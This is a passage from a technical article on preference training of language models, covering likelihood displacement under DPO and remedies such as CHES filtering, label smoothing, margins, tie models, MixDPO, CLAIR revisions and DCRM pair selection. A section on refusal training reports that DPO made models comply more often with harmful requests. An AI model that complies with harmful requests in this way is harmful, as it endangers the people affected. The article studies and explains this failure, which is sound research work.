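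Training on a single prompt with one-word answers is enough to produce the effect. Razin's team used prompts that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt. When OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Opposite answers also caused displacement. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as lower-case "yes" gained what it lost.

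The reversal of meaning comes from how a model picks its next word. The model turns the prompt into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors line up with it. Razin and colleagues proved that when DPO trains on such a pair, the other tokens that gain most are those whose vectors line up best with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

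A toy example with two dimensions shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let the first number measure agreement and the second measure how well a word works as a short answer, and put "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0). What the two words share cancels, and the remainder points towards agreement, and therefore "Yes", because "Never" is the more negative of the two. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the researchers often found that the difference pointed largely away from the preferred token's direction.

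They also proved that in this one-word setting, the chosen token can never lose probability if the prompt's hidden embedding stays fixed. So it can lose probability only when training changes that embedding, which all the possible answers share.

### Measuring similarity inside the model

Most responses are longer than one word, and the model computes a new hidden embedding before each token. For these, the researchers derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

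$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2, \qquad H_c = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding the model computes from the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response, $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens in that response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is how strongly the two responses' sums align, minus how strongly the chosen response's sum aligns with itself. A higher score means greater similarity and, according to the theory, more displacement.

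To test this, the team sorted UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs at each of five points between the lowest and the highest, and ran DPO on each set separately. In all three models tested, the chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, though at the low end they gained. Two simpler measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and a comparison of only the final hidden embeddings, failed to predict the losses. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement in ordinary data.

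The CHES score partly measures length, though. In current models, almost all hidden embeddings point in broadly similar directions. If they were the same vector $h$, the score would reduce to $|y_c|\,(|y_r|-|y_c|)\,\|h\|^2$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. The researchers found that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. To filter data, they therefore switched to a version that divides each sum by the length of its response.

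### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The most worrying result is that safety training with DPO can reduce refusals even when its only aim is to increase them. Razin's team took two models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two responses per prompt from each model on unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, and labeled refusals as better than compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a small reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

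For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training raised the probability of one refusal relative to the other, but both became less likely and compliant answers became more likely. The clearest evidence comes from a separate run on only the pairs with two refusals, where the refusal rate dropped even though nothing in the data favored compliance. The rate also dropped in a run on pairs with two compliant responses, which is less surprising because the chosen responses were compliant.

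Razin and colleagues don't claim that this happens everywhere. DPO usually improves general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in most such data. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 8 billion parameters. But their result shows that correct labels on subtle pairs can make a model worse at the behavior the labels reward, which supports changing the training rule.

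A separate reward model trained on the same pairs wouldn't fail in quite this way. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so if two refusals lose probability, other responses have to gain it. A reward model's scores have no fixed total, so lowering two of them doesn't force any other score up. If the policy started to comply with harmful requests during reinforcement learning, the reward model would also score those answers, and low scores would make them less likely again. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't evaluate the responses that gain probability.

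The reward model can have the same problem because it also computes its scores from hidden embeddings. Training it to separate two refusals can shift the score of a compliant answer that appears in none of the pairs. If that answer ends up with the highest score, reinforcement learning will favor it. But a developer can check for this before training the policy by comparing the reward model's scores for some refusals and some compliant answers.

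### Softer labels

In the formulas that follow, $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, with the scores coming from a reward model or from DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. Label smoothing replaces it with

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. This loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ and rises again beyond that point. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the best difference is 0.41, which is the correct one for a pair on which raters split 60 to 40. A close pair then has a modest target instead of an unlimited one. But if $\alpha$ is the same for the whole dataset, the clear pairs get the same modest target.

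In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues smoothed a label only when their ten reward models, on average, scored the rejected response higher, and they combined this with a margin, described below. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting point, policies trained on the resulting reward model drifted steadily, while policies trained on an ordinary one began to drift rapidly and erratically late in training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the new policies much better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on ordinary ones. Reversing the suspect labels also steadied training, so the benefit may come from reducing the weight of bad labels rather than from smoothing itself. Smoothing also helped on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the ordinary loss soon reached zero and the reward model picked up superficial patterns.

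Smoothing can limit displacement in DPO but doesn't remove its cause. Each update still follows $g_c - g_r$ and only gets smaller as $\Delta$ approaches its target. With $\beta$ at 0.1, even a target of 0.41 lets the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grow 58-fold, and both probabilities can fall in the process. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO, a DPO variant that targets the same fixed difference for every pair, so a finite target isn't enough to prevent displacement.

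### Margins that follow the strength of preference

If raters or a judge have recorded how strongly they prefer one response, the loss can use that information. The working form subtracts a margin $m$ inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

Llama 2's reward models used this loss. The formula printed in *Secrets of RLHF Part II* instead puts the margin outside the sigmoid, as $-[\log\sigma(\Delta) - m]$. Each pair's margin is fixed before training, so its gradient there is zero, and it would raise the reported loss without changing any updates. Wang and colleagues report that their margin improved accuracy, so the formula is probably a misprint and their code presumably put the margin inside the sigmoid.

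Adding a margin changes the loss on clear pairs but barely affects near-ties, whose margin is about zero. When the score gap $\Delta$ is zero, the loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.50 for a pair with no margin and 0.95 for a pair with a margin of 3. Close pairs lose influence relative to clear ones, but nothing stops their gaps from growing. This fits Llama 2's results, where the closest pairs didn't benefit. The overall gains tend to be small. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to grade the strength of each preference and gained 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on two test sets.

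Some methods give every pair the same margin, including SimPO, one of the losses compared in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025). This is wrong for subtle pairs, because a near-tie has to reach the same margin as an obvious case.

Another option is to multiply the loss by the margin, as $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$. A pair rated half a point apart gets an eighth of the weight of one rated four points apart, and an exact tie gets none, so this is a gradual form of filtering. The HelpSteer2 team found that multiplying by the margin worked better than subtracting it for reward models. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse for DPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a subtracted margin won 61.3% of comparisons against plain DPO, while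 the multiplied loss won 53.7%.

Their own method avoids strength ratings, which people give inconsistently. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and says which shows the stronger preference. The loss for the stronger pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{stronger}} - \text{sg}[\Delta_{\text{weaker}}]\big)$$

so the weaker pair's current gap becomes the margin for the stronger one. The operator $\text{sg}$ treats that gap as a constant, since otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also limit the margin to a fixed range, because training is unstable without a cap.

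How much a close pair matters now depends on how the developer matches the pairs. In one version, every pair takes the stronger role equally often. In another, the developer matches pairs at random, so close pairs are rarely the stronger ones. If there are no ties, the closest tenth of pairs then fill 1% of the stronger roles, and the most distinct tenth fill 19%.

Equal representation raised accuracy on held-out pairs to 80%, against 71% for plain DPO, by ranking more of the close pairs correctly and fewer of the distinct ones. Random matching left accuracy at 71% but produced better responses, with a 62.4% win rate against plain DPO compared with 57.8% for equal representation. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that equal representation overfits to noisy close pairs. The judge was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback itself, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time, but random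 matching also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 14.2% to 12.3%. A loss can therefore improve how well a model ranks close pairs without improving its responses as much.

### Letting a tie be a tie

All these losses assume that one response won. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) instead builds older statistical models of ties into DPO. In one of them, the Rao–Kupper model, the probabilities are

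$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - a), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(\Delta - a)\,\sigma(-\Delta - a), \qquad a = \log\nu$$

where $\nu$, which is greater than 1, sets how readily raters call a tie. If $\nu$ is 3, two equally good responses tie half the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of whichever probability matches the label. For a pair with a winner, this amounts to a fixed margin of $a$. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero, so training pulls the two scores together.

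This suits near-ties well. At the first step of DPO every $\Delta$ is zero, so a tied pair contributes no gradient and can't start displacement. It has an effect only if training on other pairs has separated two responses that raters considered equal, such as "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography".

Discarding ties, as many projects do, also distorts what a model learns from the remaining pairs. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyzes this bias for reward models. Suppose the Rao–Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ is correct and two responses' rewards differ by 0.2. The better response wins 28.9% of the time, the worse one wins 21.4%, and the rest are ties. Without the ties, the better response wins 57% of comparisons, and fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives a difference of 0.30, which is 50% larger than the true one.

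The paper leaves tests on human-labeled ties to future work, and such labels could be hard to use. PRIMEAPE's tie rates varied widely between languages, and if this was because raters had different thresholds for calling a tie, a single value of $\nu$ can't fit them all.

### Adding supervised fine-tuning

A more direct answer to displacement is to reward the policy for keeping the chosen response probable:

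$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The extra term is the ordinary loss from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Razin and colleagues showed that, in training on a single pair, it adds $\lambda\|g_c\|^2$, which is never negative, to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. A large enough $\lambda$ can therefore outweigh the decrease caused by a similar rejected response. Unlike DPO's gradient, the extra term's gradient doesn't fade once the policy ranks the pair correctly. A variant called DPOP applies its penalty only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model.

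For a close pair, the SFT term mostly reinforces what the two responses share. In the paracetamol example, most of the term would raise the probability of both the safe and the dangerous sentence.

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. Although their study best explains how the loss does harm, the researchers recommend changing the data by curating pairs with distinct responses.

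However, pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs that showed the difference the developers cared about. That may be why it worked, and selecting those pairs by their labels might have worked as well.

### Easy pairs first

Another remedy keeps the same loss but changes the order of the data. The developer sorts the pairs by $s_c - s_r$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses, and trains on the largest gaps first. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. The policy trains on close pairs only after it has learned the clearer distinctions.

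Sorting can also unintentionally reduce the influence of close pairs, because it puts them last. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, often along a cosine curve that ends near zero. In one pass along such a curve, the policy trains on the last 12% of the pairs at less than 4% of the peak rate. Part of any benefit from sorting may therefore come from barely training on the close pairs. The evidence for sorting is mixed. Pang and colleagues found that it improved DPO, whereas in Gao's experiments the order mattered little.

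### MixDPO

Pang's team combined sorting with SFT in MixDPO. They based the method on a comparison of three groups of UltraFeedback pairs, in which the small-gap group did worst. In that group the loss also fell more slowly, and the policy ranked fewer pairs correctly. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, but they report only the loss, the ranking accuracy and the gap in implicit reward, which aren't enough to tell whether the chosen responses became less probable. They also trained the three groups only with DPO, so this comparison didn't test whether small-gap pairs do better under another loss.

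MixDPO applies one of two losses to each pair, depending on its rating gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\Delta) & \text{if } s_c - s_r \ge 0.5 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x, y_{c,<t}) & \text{if } s_c - s_r < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The upper line is DPO, and the lower line is SFT on the chosen response, averaged over its $T$ tokens. The threshold of 0.5 marks 7,387 pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback, as difficult. The policy first trains on the other pairs with DPO, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then on the difficult ones with SFT.

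The table compares MixDPO with plain DPO and with the models before preference training. GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10, and the other columns are win rates.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
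| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO did better than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons but scored nearly four points lower on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent across the three benchmarks. The raw gain of 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 falls to five after correcting for length, so much of it probably reflects the judge's bias toward long answers.

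The length-controlled rate also rose in three other tests, from 2.4% to 3.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, from 2.9% to 9.2% with Llama-3-8B on the Argilla data, and from 19.5% to about 29% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MixDPO also avoided some of DPO's side effects. Mistral-7B's score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 38.5% to 30.5% after DPO but stayed at 38.5% after MixDPO.

The results depend heavily on how the developer defines a difficult pair. When the researchers replaced rating gaps with embedding distance, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate was 8.8%, and when they used a reward model's scores, it was 7.1%. Both were below plain DPO's win rate.

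### What SFT can learn from a pair

The main objection to MixDPO is that SFT never uses the rejected response. Replacing all 7,387 rejected responses with random text would leave the SFT updates unchanged. The gain can show that close pairs contain text worth imitating, but not that the policy learned what separates the two responses.

Most of these pairs may have offered nothing to learn. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest margin in the ratings, which implies that pairs below the threshold are exact ties, as all five of their examples are. In one, the user wants a creative replacement for the word "insert", and both responses offer "infuse" in almost identical sentences, each rated 8.0. The "chosen" label is arbitrary here. A tie model would treat such a pair as a tie, whereas MixDPO trains the model to imitate whichever response got the label.

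Imitation can still teach a distinction when the difference is real. Raising the probability of "six hours" in the paracetamol answer necessarily lowers the probability of "two hours" at that point in the sentence. But training on any text with the correct dose would have the same effect, so the developer wouldn't need to pay anyone for a comparison.

It isn't clear that the chosen responses are good text. After SFT on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell to 0.3%, far below where it started. The researchers suggest the dataset suits comparison better than imitation. Yet ending MixDPO with SFT on the difficult pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than the same run without those pairs, though the raw win rate hardly improved. The researchers say this stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long responses. If so, much of the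 gain may be a change in style that SFT on other short answers could also produce.

One check comes close to testing whether DPO does harm on ties. The team swapped the training methods for the closest tenth of the pairs and the next-closest tenth, so that the closest got DPO and the next-closest got SFT. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. That is consistent with DPO doing harm, but SFT on the next-closest pairs may have caused the drop instead. Running SFT on a random sample of chosen responses, with the ties left out entirely, would separate the two explanations.

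Pang's team also tested other remedies for displacement on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

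Filtering by CHES worked better than adding an SFT term, as Razin and colleagues also found on refusals. But every remedy except MixDPO did worse than plain DPO. If displacement were the main thing limiting DPO on this dataset, methods designed to prevent it should have helped. Displacement may be mostly harmless here, as Razin and colleagues suspected of general instruction data, in which case MixDPO's advantage comes from something else.

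The threshold tests are also evidence against the idea that small-gap pairs need a different loss. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 moved about 11,000 more pairs from DPO to SFT, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, where SFT covered half of the dataset, the win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as the model's starting rate. The pairs moved to SFT were close but not tied, and the policy did better when it trained on them with DPO.

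## The case for building pairs that differ in one respect

A new loss leaves the pairs unchanged. But two sampled responses of similar quality usually differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and some researchers see this variation as the real problem with close pairs. They propose making the two responses differ only in the trait to be taught.

### Which difference gets the credit

Suppose the chosen answer to the paracetamol question gives the right interval under five headings, while the rejected answer gives the wrong interval and has no headings. The label is correct, but a model can fit it by favoring the correct interval or the headings. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call this a credit-assignment problem.

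A very simple reward model shows how the credit gets divided. Let the score be $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the response, such as whether the dose is right and how many headings it has, and $w$ holds the weight on each feature. One training step on a pair changes the weights in proportion to

$$\phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)$$

Anything the two responses have in common cancels out. Here correctness differs by 1 and the number of headings by 5, so the weight on headings rises five times as much as the weight on correctness.

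More data helps only if the irrelevant differences are random. Over 10,000 pairs, a difference of 1 in correctness adds up to 10,000. If the extra five headings appear in the chosen and rejected responses equally often, they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 500. If they always appear in the chosen response, they add up to 50,000. Random differences slow learning, but the model also learns any difference that correlates with the label.

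### Revising the model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck's team proposed CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), a method for building preference pairs. The policy answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model improves that answer, changing only what needs correction, and the revision becomes the chosen response. The method assumes the revision is better, so no judge compares the two.

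In one example, the user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The policy's answer first gives the number of Parisian restaurants as two and, a line later, as three. The revision corrects the first number and keeps the outline. But it also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and removes a closing question, so even this pair differs in more than one respect.

To test the method, the researchers took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the CLAIR dataset, GPT-4 Turbo revised the policy's answers. For "on-policy judge", it chose between two of the policy's answers. The "off-policy judge" dataset used existing UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. For "stronger preferred", GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer to each prompt, which counted as better than the policy's. This last dataset is a control that uses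 the same strong writer as CLAIR but no revision.

CLAIR's pairs were the most similar, but only slightly more so than on-policy judge's. On average, 43% of the distinct tokens in a CLAIR pair appeared in both responses, compared with 39% for on-policy judge, 24% for stronger preferred and 18% for off-policy judge. Turning one response into the other took 1,108 single-character edits in CLAIR and 1,258 in on-policy judge, so a "minimal" revision was only about 12% closer to the original than a second independent answer from the same model.

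The team trained the policy on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, SFT on the chosen responses, a paired version of a loss called KTO, and two new losses, APO-zero and APO-down. Each run made 18 passes over the data, and the team tested the policy after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows each run's best result as a change in percentage points from the starting score of 41.45%.

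| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +2.45 | +0.65 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −1.20 | +2.45 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. It was the highest of 18 scores on the same 988 questions, and the average gain over the run was 2.93 points. More than half of the 7.65 points came from 267 trivia questions. On a second version of the benchmark, CLAIR's best result was only 0.6 points above the on-policy judge's best (5.95 against 5.35), although CLAIR's average over the run was still higher.

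In the stronger-preferred control, DPO on the unrevised responses lowered the score by 5 points, even though GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both datasets. SFT on those same chosen responses raised the score by 2.45 points, so the drop came from the comparison with the rejected responses rather than from the chosen text itself. This is what we would expect from the credit-assignment argument when one writer's habits always appear in the chosen response.

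With ordinary DPO, however, CLAIR did worse than letting a judge choose between two of the policy's answers, and the revised pairs helped only with a different loss.

### Similar wording and likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues recommended pairs with distinct responses, because similar ones tend to cause likelihood displacement. CLAIR instead pairs each rejected response with a similar revision. The policy also wrote the rejected responses itself, so they are probable under it, whereas it would seldom write the revisions.

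The reply from D'Oosterlinck's team is anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each probability should go. Write $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The two versions they tested are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c) + \sigma(\hat r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_c) - \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)$$

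APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits CLAIR, where the chosen response is better than what the policy writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's further. It suits data whose chosen responses are worse than the policy's own, which is common in older datasets. For example, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses. APO-down was the best objective on the off-policy dataset.

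Anchoring fixes the direction of each push, but a probability can still move the other way. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ as before, a small APO-zero step moves the parameters along

$$\delta(\hat r_c)\, g_c - \delta(\hat r_r)\, g_r, \qquad \delta(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$$

At the start of training both weights are 0.25, so the step has the same direction as DPO's, and displacement can begin the same way. The weights then separate, whereas DPO always weights the two pushes equally. For example, if the chosen response's implicit reward has fallen to −1 and the rejected one's to −5, the weights are 0.197 and 0.007, so the upward push counts about 30 times as much as the downward one. But if both rewards fall far together, both APO weights shrink and recovery is slow.

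On held-out pairs, APO-zero gave both responses the highest implicit rewards of the three methods, and APO-down gave them the lowest. DPO's rewards were similar to APO-zero's early in training and to APO-down's by the end. Benchmark results on CLAIR data followed the same order, with APO-zero gaining 7.65 points, DPO gaining 0.55 and APO-down losing 1.05. This is fair evidence that the direction matters. However, on the benchmark's second version, DPO gained 5.05 points from the same data, close to APO-zero's 5.95. The experiment also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

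### What a reviser adds

CLAIR instructs its reviser to improve three qualities of an answer by making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. Asking for a more engaging answer invites flourishes like the remark about Paris. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which usually meant that GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task. Even so, the policy's answers grew by about 520 characters after training with APO-zero and 966 after DPO.

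A reviser's habits can harm training because they always appear on the same side of the pair. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, by DPO on pairs that each contained one of its own responses and one from another model. When either could be the chosen response, the model averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. When the chosen response always came from the other model, the average was 15.9, below the model's score of roughly 16.9 before training. In CLAIR, too, the chosen response always comes from another model, and the only protection is the text that the reviser leaves unchanged.

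A reviser can also make mistakes. If it replaces a correct figure with a wrong one, the pair trains the model to prefer the error, and nobody will notice without a judge or a fact check.

Letting the policy repair its own work is one way to avoid a foreign style. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, had models solve 450 mathematics problems with each of eight strategies, such as working step by step or backwards. A small language model scored every solution from 0 to 1. When a solution scored below 0.4, the policy tried to repair it without changing the strategy, and the researchers kept the repair only if the score rose. They then paired solutions that used the same strategy, so that the difference lay in the execution. Scoring errors remain a problem, since a repair that merely sounds more coherent may also score higher.

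### Inserting one error into a good answer

A designer can also start with a correct answer, which becomes the chosen response, and damage a copy of it to make the rejected one. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) specifies exactly how to do this for reasoning problems, using three conditions: the two solutions are identical up to the error, the step with the error doesn't follow from the steps before it, and the later steps are recalculated from the wrong result.

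The driver who goes out at 60 kilometres an hour and returns at 40 shows why the last condition matters. For a route of 120 kilometres, the correct solution finds 2 hours out and 3 hours back, then divides 240 kilometres by 5 hours to get 48 kilometres an hour. If the damaged solution gives the return time as 2.5 hours, it should go on to divide 240 by 4.5 and get about 53. If it still ended with 48, a model could learn to spot the inconsistency without learning anything about the division that went wrong.

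Other projects adapt the idea to their tasks. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) has the policy edit small errors into its own correct mathematics solutions, which keeps the style constant. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) builds pairs for a task in which a model extracts items from text. The rejected responses omit a correct item, add a wrong one or replace one with another, and a limit on the number of items keeps them close to the correct answer. The paper drops an instance from the dataset if no valid rejected response can be made.

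*EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, instead builds its pairs from outputs where the policy gave the wrong verdict. The original output becomes the rejected response, and a copy with only the verdict corrected becomes the chosen one. The correction changes "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 of the 794 pairs and does the reverse in the other 389. If most pairs changed the verdict to "unsupported", the policy could satisfy them by calling every claim unsupported.

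Error insertion needs a way to verify that the original is right and the copy is wrong, which limits it mainly to mathematics, code and factual tasks. The inserted error may also be one that the policy never makes, and the policy learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly. The errors in CLAIR and *EAVer* at least come from the policy itself.

### Picking the cleanest pair from existing samples

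A developer who has several responses to each prompt can look for pairs that already come close to differing in one respect. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each possible pair by its distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_c,y_r) = \frac{\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}, \qquad p = \big|\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)\big|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, and $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one into the other. The numerator represents the difference worth learning, and the denominator represents all the differences. Suppose one pair has a score difference of 0.03 and a total distance of 430, while another has a score difference of 0.02 and a total distance of 220. The second pair gets a DCRM about 30% higher, even though its score difference is smaller. The distance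 isn't adjusted for length, so the measure tends to favor short responses.

The selection rule, best-of-$N^2$ pairing, computes DCRM for every pairing of $N$ candidate chosen responses with $N$ candidate rejected ones and keeps the pair with the highest value. The usual rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Huang and Goyal compared the two rules using DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with five sampled responses per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

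| Policy | Source of responses | Before training | Highest against lowest | Best-of-$N^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | The policy | 12.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 12.6% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | The policy | 14.2% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 19.4% | 21.7% |

With 805 prompts, any single gain of about two points could be chance, but the new rule did better in three of the four comparisons and tied in the other. Across datasets, average DCRM correlated with improvement at 0.59. The difference in log-probability alone correlated almost as strongly, at −0.55.

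The reward model's score is the most important part of the formula. For Llama-2-7B-Chat's own samples, leaving out the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0%, leaving out the log-probability difference lowered it to 22.1%, and leaving out the reward model's score lowered it to 14.8%. Without that score, the rule picks the two most similar responses even when the difference between them isn't worth learning, and the policy learns little from them.

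Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Even in the best of the original datasets, only 43% of those differences were both relevant to quality and in the chosen response's favor. Best-of-$N^2$ pairing changed this share by less than three percentage points, so it cleans up the data but doesn't come close to isolating one difference.

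### How much else has to match

If variation does harm mainly when it lines up with the label, the two responses may not need to match closely. Another of Huang and Goyal's comparisons supports this. They paired responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and labeled the same pairs in two ways. Training on labels from a reward model raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. Always labeling Gemma's response the winner, because Gemma is the stronger model, lowered it to 10.3%. The two sets of labels differed on only about 30% of the pairs. Some of the fixed rule's labels on those pairs were probably wrong, but the rule also put all of Gemma's habits, including its emojis, on the winning side, and the trained policy picked up such habits.

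*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also used a fixed winner, always preferring the response from Qwen 2.5 3B to the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0. SFT on chosen responses from models weaker than the one being trained lowered performance, so the benefit came from the comparison between chosen and rejected responses.

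Each pair consists of two independent answers, not near-copies. The pairs may have worked because models from one family write alike, so the consistent difference between them is mostly ability. That explanation fits both studies but hasn't been tested directly. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o changed little, giving an average of 62.9. The recipe also has limits, since pairing the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made the policy worse, and both responses lost probability during training.

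A smaller experiment from the same paper used pairs that differed only in their number of headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After researchers trained it by DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average was 6.1. Pairs that differ in one respect can therefore teach a model very efficiently to do more of something, but they don't show how much is enough, so a designer who wants slightly more caution could get far too much.

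### The size of the remaining difference

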